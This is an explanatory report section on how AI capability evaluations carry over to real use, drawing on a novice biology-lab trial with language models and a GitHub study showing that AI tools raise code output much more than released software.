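Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between results on written tests and in the laboratory. First, experts write the test questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. The models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials, which a trained biologist would have been more likely to notice. Second, participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. In the group with language models, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful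 than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial shows what the 2025 models did for novices much better than any written test could. It is weaker evidence of what newer models would do, or of what the same models would do for a skilled person with bad intentions. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

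### More code and slightly more software

In software, by contrast, AI clearly helps with the task, and the question is what happens next. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did afterward.

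The first generation of tools suggested code as the developer typed, the second wrote and edited code alongside the developer, and the third worked alone on whole tasks. A developer who had adopted all three made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. The increase was smaller at each step closer to finished software.

| Measure | Output after adopting all three tools, as a multiple of the level without them |
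|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Proposed changes for others to review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four online stores for apps and other software. They found a moderate increase in the number of new apps, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good, or users need longer to find them.

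The likely explanation for the shrinking effect is that writing code is only one part of making software. People still have to review the changes, decide what to build and prepare releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model has one stage and gives both inputs equal weight:

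output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1, so output is also 1. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it to only 1.26.

This wasn't a randomised experiment, so developers who adopted the tools may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. Demirer and colleagues addressed this partly by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI. They couldn't measure the software's quality directly, and they didn't cover programs that companies write for their own use.

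An assessor who counted commits would greatly overestimate how much useful software AI had added. But the study offers only limited reassurance about misuse, because a criminal who wants to break into a company doesn't need a colleague to approve the code or a large audience to download it. These human bottlenecks may limit malware much less than ordinary software, and they will limit ordinary software less if AI gets better at reviewing code.

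### Testing in real use

The obvious way to find out whether success carries over is to test systems in the situations that matter. Testing in real use can include the novice's confusion and the reviewer's backlog, which no list of questions will capture. It also measures what the person and the model can do together, which is what a threshold about helping novices concerns.

Real-world tests are slow, however. Two of the companies released new models during the eight weeks of the biology trial, and the results came out about six months after it ended. Some of the most important questions are also too dangerous to test directly, such as whether a model can help someone start a pandemic. The trial's harmless virus was a good substitute, but the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would slow down a real attacker.

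Assessors will therefore keep relying mainly on quick tests, and can use occasional trials to learn how to interpret them. For example, if a new model scores much higher than those in the biology trial on the same written tests, that is a good reason to repeat the trial with the new model. It would also help to track each step, as Hong and colleagues did, and to plan for lower success rates than experts expect. The specialists and experienced forecasters whom Hong and colleagues surveyed predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without a language model and 27% with one.
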